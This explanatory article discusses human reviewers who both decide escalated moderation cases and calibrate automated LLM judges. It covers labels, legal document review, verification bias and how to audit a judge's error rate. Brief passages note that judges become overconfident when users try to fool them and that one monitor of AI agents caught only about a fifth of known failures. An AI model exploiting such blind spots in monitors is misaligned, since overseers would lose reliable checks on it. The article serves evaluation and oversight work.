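# Human reviewers who both decide cases and calibrate automated evaluators

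## The two jobs and how one person comes to hold both

An automated judge is a model, now usually a large language model, that scores, classifies or gives a verdict on cases such as social network posts, student essays or another AI system's answers. Organisations use these judges because they have far more cases than they can pay people to read, but few let the judge decide every case. A case goes to a person when the judge's confidence is low, when the stakes are high or when someone objects, and that person's decision is binding. The organisation also keeps the decision as a record of what the judge should have answered. The reviewer is the person whose decisions serve both purposes.

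Deciding cases and calibrating automated evaluators now make up much of human moderators' work on large platforms. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes these moderators mostly as reviewers of edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, labellers of training data. Similar double roles exist in legal document review and essay scoring. However, researchers have mostly studied deciding and labelling separately, so claims about the combined role often rely on evidence about only one of the two jobs.

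### The vocabulary

Escalating a case means sending it to a reviewer. Adjudication is the reviewer's binding decision on a case that the judge or other reviewers left unsettled. Many escalated cases are edge cases, meaning that the written rules do not clearly settle them, but a plain violation, such as a death threat, can also go to a person because the stakes are high. A label is a human answer that the organisation stores as the reference for measuring or adjusting the judge. A golden set is a fixed, versioned collection of cases whose labels experts have carefully agreed on.

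Calibration means checking the judge against human labels and adjusting its instructions, examples or thresholds to fit them. Confidence calibration is a narrower, statistical property. It means that the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 800 of 1,000 verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. A judge can have either kind of calibration without the other. For example, after adjustment it may match the reviewers on 95 of 100 cases but still report 99% confidence on all 100.

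The distinction matters to reviewers because escalation often depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge is overconfident, its mistakes can stay out of the queue. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites Lu and colleagues' finding that moderation models built on language models tend towards overconfidence when the inputs change or when users try to fool them. Sometimes the confidence is given only as a word, such as "high" in a sample output in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. An organisation can find out what share of "high" verdicts is right only by checking a good number of them against labels.

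Three measures recur in this field.

- Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags: if 100 posts break the rules and it flags 80 of them, sensitivity is 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags: 45 flags among 900 acceptable posts make a rate of 5%.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce, or (observed − expected) / (1 − expected): if two raters agree on 90% of posts and chance predicts 50%, kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

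Each can mislead when violations are rare. In the example just given, the judge flags 125 posts, and 45 of those, more than a third, are acceptable. Kappa also changes, because two raters who each flag only 10 posts in 100 would agree on 82 by chance, so the same 90% agreement now yields a kappa of about 0.44. An average can also hide wide variation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication that measured agreement between experts and language models with a weighted form of kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

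All these numbers depend on someone's labels, and in moderation those labels depend on the policy being applied. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that the same post can correctly receive different labels under different policies.

### One post through the loop

Suppose a craft forum adopts the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide. The policy treats unsolicited promotion as spam but allows a single promotional message that fits its context. A beginner asks why her glaze keeps cracking. A potter answers at length and adds a link to his own paid course. She asked for help but not for a course, and the policy does not make clear which of the two clauses applies.

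The judge takes the policy and the post as input and returns "violation" with low confidence. That output alone has no effect on the potter. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a division the forum might copy, in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The forum's system removes nothing below a set confidence, so the post joins the review queue. A policy's text can also provide for manual review, and OpenAI's guide recommends including it wherever the rules leave room for doubt.

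A reviewer reads the whole thread, concludes that the link answers the question and lets the post stand, which closes the matter for the potter. She notes the clause she relied on, much as Meta's reviewers mark the policy behind their decision when they find a violation, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022).

The forum now stores the text of the post with the label "acceptable". If the automated judge is a conventional classifier, engineers add the post to the training data and retrain, though one label among thousands has little effect on the result. If the judge works from a written policy, the forum can add the potter's post to the prompt, the model's instructions. OpenAI's guide suggests including four to six short examples close to the line between violation and non-violation. The policy team can instead add a sentence to the policy about links that answer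 a question.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that the volume of a large training set reduces the effect of individual misunderstandings, and that a policy in a prompt lacks this protection. This seems to mean that a single reviewer's decision can influence a prompted system far more than one trained on a large dataset, if someone picks that decision as an example.

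Next month the automated judge passes a hundred similar posts with high confidence, so no reviewer sees them. If the reviewer's earlier decision was right, the forum has saved a hundred reviews. If it was wrong, the forum has a hundred advertisements, and none of them will be sent to her for low confidence. She would see one only through a complaint or an audit sample, a random draw from the cases the judge decided alone.

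### What a decision needs and what a label needs

The potter needs an answer soon from someone who has looked at his case, and a way to dispute it. Neumann and colleagues hold that people should be able to contest or appeal moderation actions. They also hold that a language model should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because it cannot take responsibility for its output.

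A label is not urgent, so a second reviewer can look at the post next week without harming the potter. The reviewer must reach the label independently, because a label copied from the judge's verdict cannot show that the judge was wrong. The label also has to represent a whole class of posts, most of which the reviewer will never see.

These demands conflict when a decision depends on context. Perhaps the reviewer let the link stand partly because she knew that the potter had been helping beginners for years. That may be a fair reason for the decision, but a judge that receives only the text of the post can't see his history, and the stored label would push it towards allowing such links from anybody. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately kept such reasons out of the training data for CoPE, a small model that applies written policies to content. Their policies avoid criteria that depend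 on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

Large platforms have long dealt with the problem by giving most reviewers no discretion. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe how policy teams write black-and-white rules for front-line reviewers so that different reviewers, and the models trained to predict their decisions, reach the same answer. Escalation and policy teams can judge edge cases using their wider understanding of what the platform wants, but they are slow and handle a tiny fraction of cases. The front-line rules presumably produce good labels but occasionally lead to unfair decisions. This arrangement also leaves the hardest cases to the people with the most discretion, and the reasons for deciding those cases are the least likely to fit into a label.

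The queue is also a skewed sample. Posts arrive there because the judge had trouble with them or because a user complained, so the judge's error rate on them doesn't indicate its overall error rate. Kim criticises the common practice of validating a judge on whatever expert-rated cases are convenient. She proposes selecting cases for human rating with known probabilities, but posts in an escalation queue aren't selected that way.

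A rule change can make a label out of date without making the original decision wrong. If the forum bans all course links next year, the reviewer will still have been right about the potter under the rules at the time, but the label will be wrong. Palla and colleagues note that relabeling old data after guidelines change is often impractical.

A successful appeal can also correct the decision in a case without correcting the automated system. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described an example in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. A human reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of forbidden pictures, and in January 2022 Meta's software matched the user's post to the bank and removed it. Across the platform, 215 people appealed against removals of the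 same cartoon and 210 won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company had still not reviewed the entry. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so a second opinion had not prevented the error.

An image bank is cruder than a language-model judge and repeats a mistake only on identical or nearly identical pictures, where people can find it. A bad example in a judge's prompt would also affect posts that resemble it, and those errors would be harder to trace.

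### From labelled examples to written policies

The earliest moderation software matched keywords and known files. With machine learning, human decisions also became training data. In the pipeline that Palla and colleagues call traditional, policy staff write guidelines, people label content by those guidelines, and engineers train a model on the labels and use it to flag new content. A platform can hire annotators just for the labelling, but one that already employs people to decide cases can get labels from their decisions at little extra cost. This saving is probably how one person came to hold both jobs. Meta wrote in 2022 that its reviewers were training its technology whenever they made a decision.

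The pipeline's weakness was that the classifier never received the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier had to infer the rules from what the examples in each category had in common, and it had to be retrained whenever the policy changed.

OpenAI had proposed a different use for human labels two years earlier, in August 2023. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) sets out a procedure in three steps:

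1. Policy experts write a guideline, pick a small number of examples and label them according to the guideline. This is the golden set.
2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, receives the guideline and labels the same examples without access to the experts' answers.
3. The experts go through the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the guideline where its wording turns out to be ambiguous.

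The experts repeat the second and third steps until the policy satisfies them. They can then use the result to moderate directly or, for large volumes, train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. The procedure treats a disagreement as possible evidence of a flaw in the policy, whereas the older pipeline would tend to count it as an error by the model or the annotator.

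The experts in this procedure only calibrate the evaluator, however. Their examples are test material, so no user is waiting for the outcome. Deciding cases comes up near the end, where OpenAI expects automation to free people for the complex edge cases "most needed for policy refinement". These are also the cases that users most need a person to decide.

Dave Willner, whom OpenAI thanked in its 2023 acknowledgements, later co-wrote *CoPE*, which extends the idea. He and his colleagues wrote each policy in two equivalent wordings and used a tool built on GPT-4 to label the same content under both. People examined only the items whose two labels differed, chose the more faithful reading and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels reached an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserve the flag with the share of deserving items that get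 one.) Their choices went into the labels that trained CoPE. The method saves much labour, but an item that the tool mislabelled in the same way under both wordings would not reach a person at that stage.

Since then, developers have released judges that take the written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning, so a team can change the rules by editing text. Such systems still use human labels. OpenAI trained the internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reproducing the correct judgments of human experts. In one internal test, OpenAI applied several policies to each item at once and counted the model as correct only if it matched the golden set under every policy.

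Labels are now also used to check whether the prompt conveys the policy at all, which the older pipeline hardly needed to do. Palla and colleagues consider this hard to verify any other way, partly because even turning paragraphs into bullet points can change a model's verdicts.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and costly to run on everything. It therefore screens content with small classifiers first. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this arrangement, in which small, fast models handle most content and language models handle grey-area cases such as sarcasm and complex harassment. Human reviewers used to decide some of these cases. Where a platform works this way, its reviewers probably see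 harder cases on average than before. Meta's March 2026 plans likewise leave the most complex and high-impact decisions to people.

A reviewer who finds such a judge misapplying a clause can sometimes fix the problem by rewording the policy. But Neumann and colleagues point out that the platform's policy is only one of several layers of instructions, and that the model is meant to give priority to its developer's. The new wording may therefore have less effect than it would on a human moderator, so the platform has to test it against labels to see whether it works.

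## Whether the same people should do both jobs

A reviewer who decides a case and then rewords the policy does both jobs. Her employer could instead have her only decide cases and have a separate team calibrate the automated evaluator. Combining the jobs is cheaper and faster, but it makes her mistakes harder to notice.

### What people learn by deciding cases

People often don't know exactly what their standards are until they apply them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine practitioners who tried EvalGen, a tool for building automated judges (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

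In EvalGen, GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short Python programs and some as prompts for a language-model judge. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those grades. The participants therefore graded outputs and shaped the judge in the same session.

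All nine participants had built language-model systems for a company or product. They had up to 40 minutes each and thought aloud as they worked. In the default task, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without counting hashtags as entities. The participants had to come up with a set of checks for its answers.

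Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass an answer if most of its entities were proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether answers should keep hashtags or name the thing behind them, such as "Nike" for "#Nike", only after seeing answers do both, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

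These criteria depended on the outputs that people saw. Someone who graded a better model's answers might never have relaxed the proper-noun rule. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers they were grading. They compare this to courts, where standards develop as new cases arrive, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through grading.

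If moderators learn in the same way, a team that writes every criterion in advance will miss some. Having to decide the potter's case showed the craft forum that its spam policy was unclear about links in helpful answers.

The study by Shankar and colleagues has limits as evidence about reviewers, however. The participants were developers, and no user was waiting for their grades. Several changed earlier grades, which is harder for a moderator who has already deleted the post. It's also unclear whether the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule had realised it was too strict or had lowered their standard to what the model could do. One of them twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

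Criteria drift is a good reason for the people who set the criteria to read cases. They don't also have to decide those cases, because a separate calibration team could read the same posts. Combining the jobs is also cheaper and faster.

Expert reading is slow. *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2015) cites a legal review in which 225 attorneys averaged 14.8 documents an hour each. At that rate, a lawyer would need about 135 hours to decide 2,000 documents, and a separate team would need another 135 to label them again.

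A reviewer who is allowed to edit the judge's prompt can also fix a problem on the day she finds it. If she has to report it to another team, the report may wait for weeks, as the alert about the Colombian cartoon did at Meta.

### When reviewers mark their own work

Shankar and colleagues also ran a test without the nine participants, comparing EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor. On a set of 100 product descriptions, EvalGen used criteria chosen by people and 16 graded outputs. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%, and both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two did equally well, each catching a third of the bad outputs. This suggests that a little human attention can improve an automated judge, at least on some tasks. But the research team both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded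 the outputs that served as the answer key, so some of EvalGen's advantage may come from the same people making both sets of judgments.

Reviewers who tune a judge and then test it on their own labels have the same problem. Suppose the forum's policy team meant to ban all links to paid courses, but the reviewer believes that a link is fine if it answers a question. She checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain such links. The judge flags those 100, as the policy team intended, and is right about the other 900. She counts the 100 flags as errors and reports 90% agreement. She then adds a sentence to the prompt so that the judge allows the links. Agreement with her labels rises to 100%, but the judge's accuracy under the policy team's rule falls from 100% to 90%.

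Her figures would not show this, because the same misreading is in the decisions, the prompt and the labels. A second person might have read the clause differently and challenged her reading. But two people who attended the same training session may make the same mistake.

Deadlines probably make the problem worse. If the reviewer can see the judge's verdict, she can often agree with a click, while overruling it may mean writing a reason. With 40 cases left at the end of a shift, she has a motive to agree. Each agreement closes a case and counts as evidence that the judge was right. Even without a deadline, seeing a suggested answer can pull a person's judgment towards it, which is called anchoring. A reviewer whose manager rewards her for improving the judge has another reason not to find its errors.

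### Precedents in medicine and banking

Clinical trials often divide the work. The treating doctor decides on care immediately. In many large trials, a committee of other specialists later reads the records and decides whether an event meets the trial's definition of, say, a heart attack. The committee members don't know whether the patient received the drug or the comparison treatment, so their hopes for the drug can't influence their decisions.

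The doctor's choice of treatment is like a reviewer's decision, and the committee's finding is like a label. On the forum, a second person would label the potter's post without seeing the judge's verdict or the first reviewer's. A committee that works from records may lack information the doctor had at the bedside. For labels, this can help, because the judge lacks that information too, just as it lacked the potter's history.

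In banking, the usual precedent for separation is independent validation, in which people who did not build a model examine it. On 17 April 2026, three US federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this, SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge" as part of sound practice, meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. The guidance also warns of conflicts of interest, for example where the groups that develop and validate models have different incentives. Yet it says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank could presumably meet that standard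 without a separate validation department, as long as someone able to criticise the model did so.

The regulators also want the model's users involved. They note that business managers may question a model's assumptions when its results surprise them, and that these questions improve the model. In moderation, the closest equivalent would be to let reviewers propose changes to the judge while someone else measures whether the changes worked.

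This precedent carries limited authority for automated judges. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, states that the guidance is not enforceable and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a judge built on a large language model, even if a bank owns the judge. The regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

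### Legal document review as a test

Lawyers have held a similar double role for more than a decade. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents that match the other side's request, and there can be more than a million documents to search. A lawyer codes a document as responsive if it matches the request and as non-responsive if it doesn't. This coding largely determines whether the document is handed over, although the lawyers may still withhold it as privileged. It also trains software that ranks the remaining documents, so that the lawyers can next read those most likely to be responsive.

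A firm can use that software only to set the reading order, and have people read every document before handing it over. Or it can treat the software's classification as final for documents that nobody reads. The second use is more like an automated judge, because a mistake the software learned from the lawyers' coding can go straight into the result.

Early arguments were about who should do the training. e-Discovery Team's *Less Is More* (2013), an article on a practitioners' blog, advised using as few reviewers as possible, on the principle that bad input produces bad output. Its author remained sceptical of experiments by the company Catalyst in which deliberately wrong training input still led to better results than manual review. William Webber, an information scientist, told the author that even quite a few mistakes by the trainer might not matter too much.

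Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, trained classifiers on coding by people other than the person whose view of relevance was authoritative, then tested them against the authoritative view. The classifiers became significantly worse at yes-or-no classification, while their rankings suffered less. To find as many relevant documents, a reader would have to read 25% further down the ranking on average, for example 12,500 documents instead of 10,000. A firm that reads every document before handing it over can accept this as extra work. An organisation that lets an automated evaluator decide cases alone has more reason to worry because it relies on the yes-or-no classification.

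Vinjumur's 2015 study complicated the advice to rely on experts. Ordinary assessors had labelled 6,766 Enron emails, with their attachments, as privileged or not. Privileged emails are those the client can keep confidential because they concern legal advice. A senior litigator then judged 536 of the emails again: 237 whose labels research teams had appealed, 76 on which two assessors had disagreed and 223 drawn at random.

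Vinjumur trained classifiers on three sets of about 280 emails each. The first set came mostly from the disputed emails and used the litigator's labels. The second contained the same emails with the assessors' labels. The third contained randomly chosen emails that the litigator had never reviewed, also with the assessors' labels. The classifiers trained on the third set did best on a separate test set, even though they were scored against the litigator's labels. Training on the litigator's labels for the disputed emails, rather than the assessors', clearly helped only one of three kinds of classifier, the one that used both an email's text and the names of its senders and recipients.

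The confidence intervals were wide, and the classifiers were small and predated large language models. Still, the result is a concern for an organisation that trains its judge mainly on escalated cases. The emails or posts its experts review may be poor training examples, even if the experts judge them well.

A more recent dispute shows what happens when someone else sets the standard. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool with a conventional review of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Cameron reported in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI found 88% of the responsive documents, while a 24-person team using ranking software found 64%.

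Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that these figures aren't comparable. The team had the final say on each document in one process but not in the other. The figures also depended on an expert who had independently coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The team rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the team considered responsive. Between them they marked roughly 150 documents as responsive, and both marked about 48 of these, an overlap of 0.322.

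The conventional process selected only documents that the team had already coded as responsive, but the expert coded just 39% of them as responsive. The figure would have been 100% if the team's own coding had been the standard. A team that checks its selections against its own coding can't detect this kind of disagreement, however careful it is. Cormack and Grossman point out that such disagreement doesn't make either side's coding unreasonable.

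An independent expert does not provide a fixed standard either. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which a state archivist judged the same records at different times and did not fully agree with himself. His judgments had overlaps between 0.602 and 0.806, far higher than the overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between different professional reviewers in the other studies they cite.

The team's coding worked surprisingly well as training data. Cormack and Grossman used 2,000 of the team's decisions to train a conventional classifier, whose overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than the team's own 0.322. A classifier may smooth out some of the errors in its training labels, but it would also learn any misreading that most of the team shared. The gain is small, given that the generative tool's overlap ranged from 0.275 to 0.421 depending on whether borderline documents counted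 as responsive. The study covers one legal matter, and Cormack and Grossman were testing a method they had developed.

Together these studies suggest that people who decide cases can provide useful training labels even if they disagree with the expert fairly often. They are less suitable as the only source of labels for measuring the judge. But none of these studies compares one group of reviewers doing both jobs with two separate groups. Vinjumur's comes closest, but it varies the labels and the choice of documents rather than the division of work.

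### Four ways to divide the jobs

An organisation can choose an arrangement between a single team that does both jobs and two fully separate teams. It can keep the same reviewers but have them label a separate set of cases for measurement, or it can have senior staff check the work of junior staff.

Using different cases would avoid relying on disputed ones, but reviewers' judgments may depend on which cases they see together. In a laboratory study, *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack found that assessors called the same documents relevant at a rate of 0.54 when the surrounding documents were chosen at random or because the software was unsure about them. The rate was 0.42 when the software had chosen the surrounding documents as likely to be relevant. A reviewer who spends the morning on likely violations and the afternoon on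 a random sample may therefore apply somewhat different standards to each.

The second or third arrangement below is probably a reasonable compromise for most organisations. Reviewers can propose changes to the judge in all four arrangements, but nobody should approve a change only because the judge's verdicts now match those of the person who proposed it.

| Arrangement | What it gains | What it risks | When it fits |
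|---|---|---|---|
| Same people and same cases: each decision also becomes a label | Labels cost almost nothing extra, and problems reach the judge quickly | One misreading enters the decisions and the yardstick; disputed cases dominate the labels | Early development, while the rules are still changing and the organisation can easily reverse mistakes |
| Same people and different cases: reviewers decide escalated cases and separately label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts | The sample represents ordinary cases, and no user is waiting for the labels | A reviewer's misreading can still enter both jobs; the extra labels take time | Small teams that need a fair estimate of the judge's errors |
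| Tiers of seniority: front-line reviewers decide most cases; senior reviewers settle disputes and check a sample of labels | Scarce expert time goes further, and someone can correct front-line misreadings | Nobody may check the senior reviewers, who can lose sight of ordinary cases | Large caseloads with a recognised authority on the rules, as in legal review |
| Separate teams: one decides cases and the other labels and tests independently | Disagreements expose errors that one team would miss | Higher cost, slower handovers and labellers who know less about the cases | High stakes, or accuracy figures that outsiders will rely on |

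## Choosing cases for review and estimating the judge's errors

However an organisation divides the work, it has to choose which cases people review. Escalated cases are a skewed sample, so the share on which reviewers overrule the judge is usually far higher than the judge's overall error rate. That share also leaves out every mistake the judge made with confidence.

Automated judges can make a substantial share of their errors with high confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. When JEV chose the better of two answers, its confidence was 0.9 or more in 12% to 21% of its errors. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the share was 25% to 41%. A system that sent reviewers only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have missed all of these errors. JEV's confidence also predicted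 its errors less well when the worse answer was written more elaborately than the better one.

### The same fault in medical testing

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable examination that would show whether the test was right. For example, men who have a biopsy for prostate cancer usually had a high result on the PSA blood test, so doctors learn little about the cancers the test missed.

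Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of the 55 with disease, a sensitivity of 91%.

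But the 5 missed cases came from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the scan probably missed about 50 cases in all. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 diseased patients, so the scan caught about 67 of 117, or 57%. The uncorrected figures overstated both the share of diseased patients the scan caught and its false positive rate, which falls from 42% to 9% after the correction.

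A moderation team that reviews mainly flagged posts will make the same mistake. It sees the judge's false alarms but few of the violations the judge missed, so the judge seems to miss almost nothing.

Researchers have often overlooked the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in evaluating language models when people mostly check the answers a model was unsure about.

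### A queue of 10,000 cases

Suppose a judge handles 10,000 cases a week. It escalates 500 and decides the other 9,500 alone. It also records a provisional verdict on each escalated case, so the platform can compare that verdict with the reviewer's decision.

| | Cases | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Decided by the judge alone | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
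| All cases | 10,000 | 340 | 3.4% |

Estimating the judge's error rate from the escalated cases alone gives 30%. The judge's true rate weights each group's error rate by its share of the cases: 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034, or 3.4%. More than half of the wrong verdicts are in the group that nobody reviewed. If the reviewers correct all 150 errors in their queue, 190 people still get a wrong decision, an error rate of 1.9% for the judge and reviewers together.

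The 30% also doesn't reliably show whether the judge is getting better. An improved judge might settle the easier half of the old queue by itself, leaving reviewers with only the harder cases, and they might then overrule it more often than before.

In practice the platform doesn't know the 2%. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what reviewed cases can establish without assumptions about the rest. If people have reviewed only the 500 escalated cases, the judge's overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all its other verdicts were right, to 96.5%, if they were all wrong. Hard cases may still help a team improve the judge, but they can't narrow this range.

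A random sample can be used to estimate the judge's error rate. Suppose the platform draws 300 of the 9,500 cases at random and has reviewers decide them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge is wrong in 2% of cases, the platform should expect to find about 6 errors. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300), or about 1.6 percentage points either way, for a range of 0.4% to 3.6%.

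That formula assumes chance is equally likely to push the count up or down, which is a poor approximation when the count is so small. If the auditors found one error, the range would extend below zero. If they found none, the margin would be zero, even though 300 cases can't prove that the judge never errs. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, avoids both problems. For 6 errors in 300, it runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, extending further above the 2% estimate than below it. For no errors, it runs from zero to 1.2%.

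The escalated cases contribute 1.5 percentage points to the judge's overall error rate, with no sampling error because reviewers decided all of them. The audited group contributes between 0.7 and 4.1 points, so the overall rate is probably between 2.2% and 5.6%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many audited cases, which would require much more of the reviewers' time.

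Better use of the judge's confidence may save some of that effort. Choi and colleagues simulated an auditor who could check only some of the answers that models gave to exam questions with known solutions. They sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence, sampled at random within each band and weighted each band by its size. The estimates were sound even though the models' confidence was often much too high, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers.

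How the labels were divided among the bands mattered more. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger bands got more. Most of a judge's decisions are usually high-confidence, so an audit of its overall error rate should use most of its labels on those cases. These results come from multiple-choice questions with undisputed answers, and human labels in moderation are less certain.

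### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

The same method works when cases have very different chances of selection. Each reviewed case is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Reviewers saw every escalated case, so each of those has a weight of 1. They saw 300 of the other 9,500, so each audited case has a weight of about 31.7. They found 150 wrong verdicts among the escalated cases and 6 among the audited ones, so the estimated total is 150 + 6 × 31.7, or about 340 wrong verdicts.

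A platform can therefore audit a larger share of the posts where it expects more errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 posts come from new accounts. The platform audits one in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest, 185 posts in all. The reviewers find 4 errors among the new accounts and 1 among the others. The raw error rate is 5 in 185, or 2.7%. But each error among the new accounts represents 10 posts, and the one among the others represents 100, so the estimated total is 140 errors in 9,500 posts, or 1.5%.

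The example also shows how a reviewer's single mistake on a heavily weighted post can distort the result. One more error among the established accounts would raise the total from 140 to 240.

Weighting also requires that every case has some chance of selection and that the platform knows that chance. Appeals and complaints don't meet the second condition, because nobody knows how likely a given user was to complain. People also rarely appeal against a decision to leave their own spam up. A platform can therefore use complaints to find problems, but not to estimate how common they are.

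### Correcting the count of violations

Sometimes a platform wants to know what share of its content breaks the rules, rather than how often the judge is wrong. It can't rely on a count of the judge's flags, because the judge misses some violations and flags some acceptable posts. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model judges.

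Call the judge's sensitivity r and its false positive rate f. The flagged posts consist of the violations it catches and the acceptable posts it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of posts, with r = 0.90 and f = 0.02. The true rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. (This matches the error rate in the queue above only by coincidence.) Among 10,000 posts, about 341 break the rules, and the judge catches 307 of them. It also flags 193 of the 9,659 acceptable posts, for a total of 500 flagged posts.

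The estimated true rate depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. It would be 2.3% if f were 3%, and 4.5% if f were 1%. A platform that estimated f from escalated posts could make a much larger error, because the judge makes the most mistakes on those posts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close together, because it then divides by a very small number. Some judges have come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models assess feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

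If rejecting bad feedback counts as flagging a violation, r is below 0.25 and f is below 0.04. With a gap of 0.21, the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost five. The models' overall accuracy looked respectable because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. The models in this test are now old, but a newer judge with high accuracy could have the same weakness.

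*Catching One in Five (2026)* concerns a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch, the judge reported no violations. The correction formula can't return a rate above zero for that batch, however many violations there were, so only independent human checks could put a limit on the true rate.

Estimating r and f requires human labels, which might be better used for a direct audit. Choi and colleagues compared the two uses for 56 pairings in which one language model checked another's exam answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as a simple random audit. The comparison still favours the judge, because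 it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label.

The calculation changes if the platform can use the same r and f many times, but a judge's error rates may differ on new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used the correction in a study of scientific peer review, where a judge had to recognise when two reviewers made similar points. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 pairs that were not similar. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including some between two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested. Even if the rates do carry over, 3 false positives in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere between 0.7% and 9%.

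### Pinterest's daily measurement

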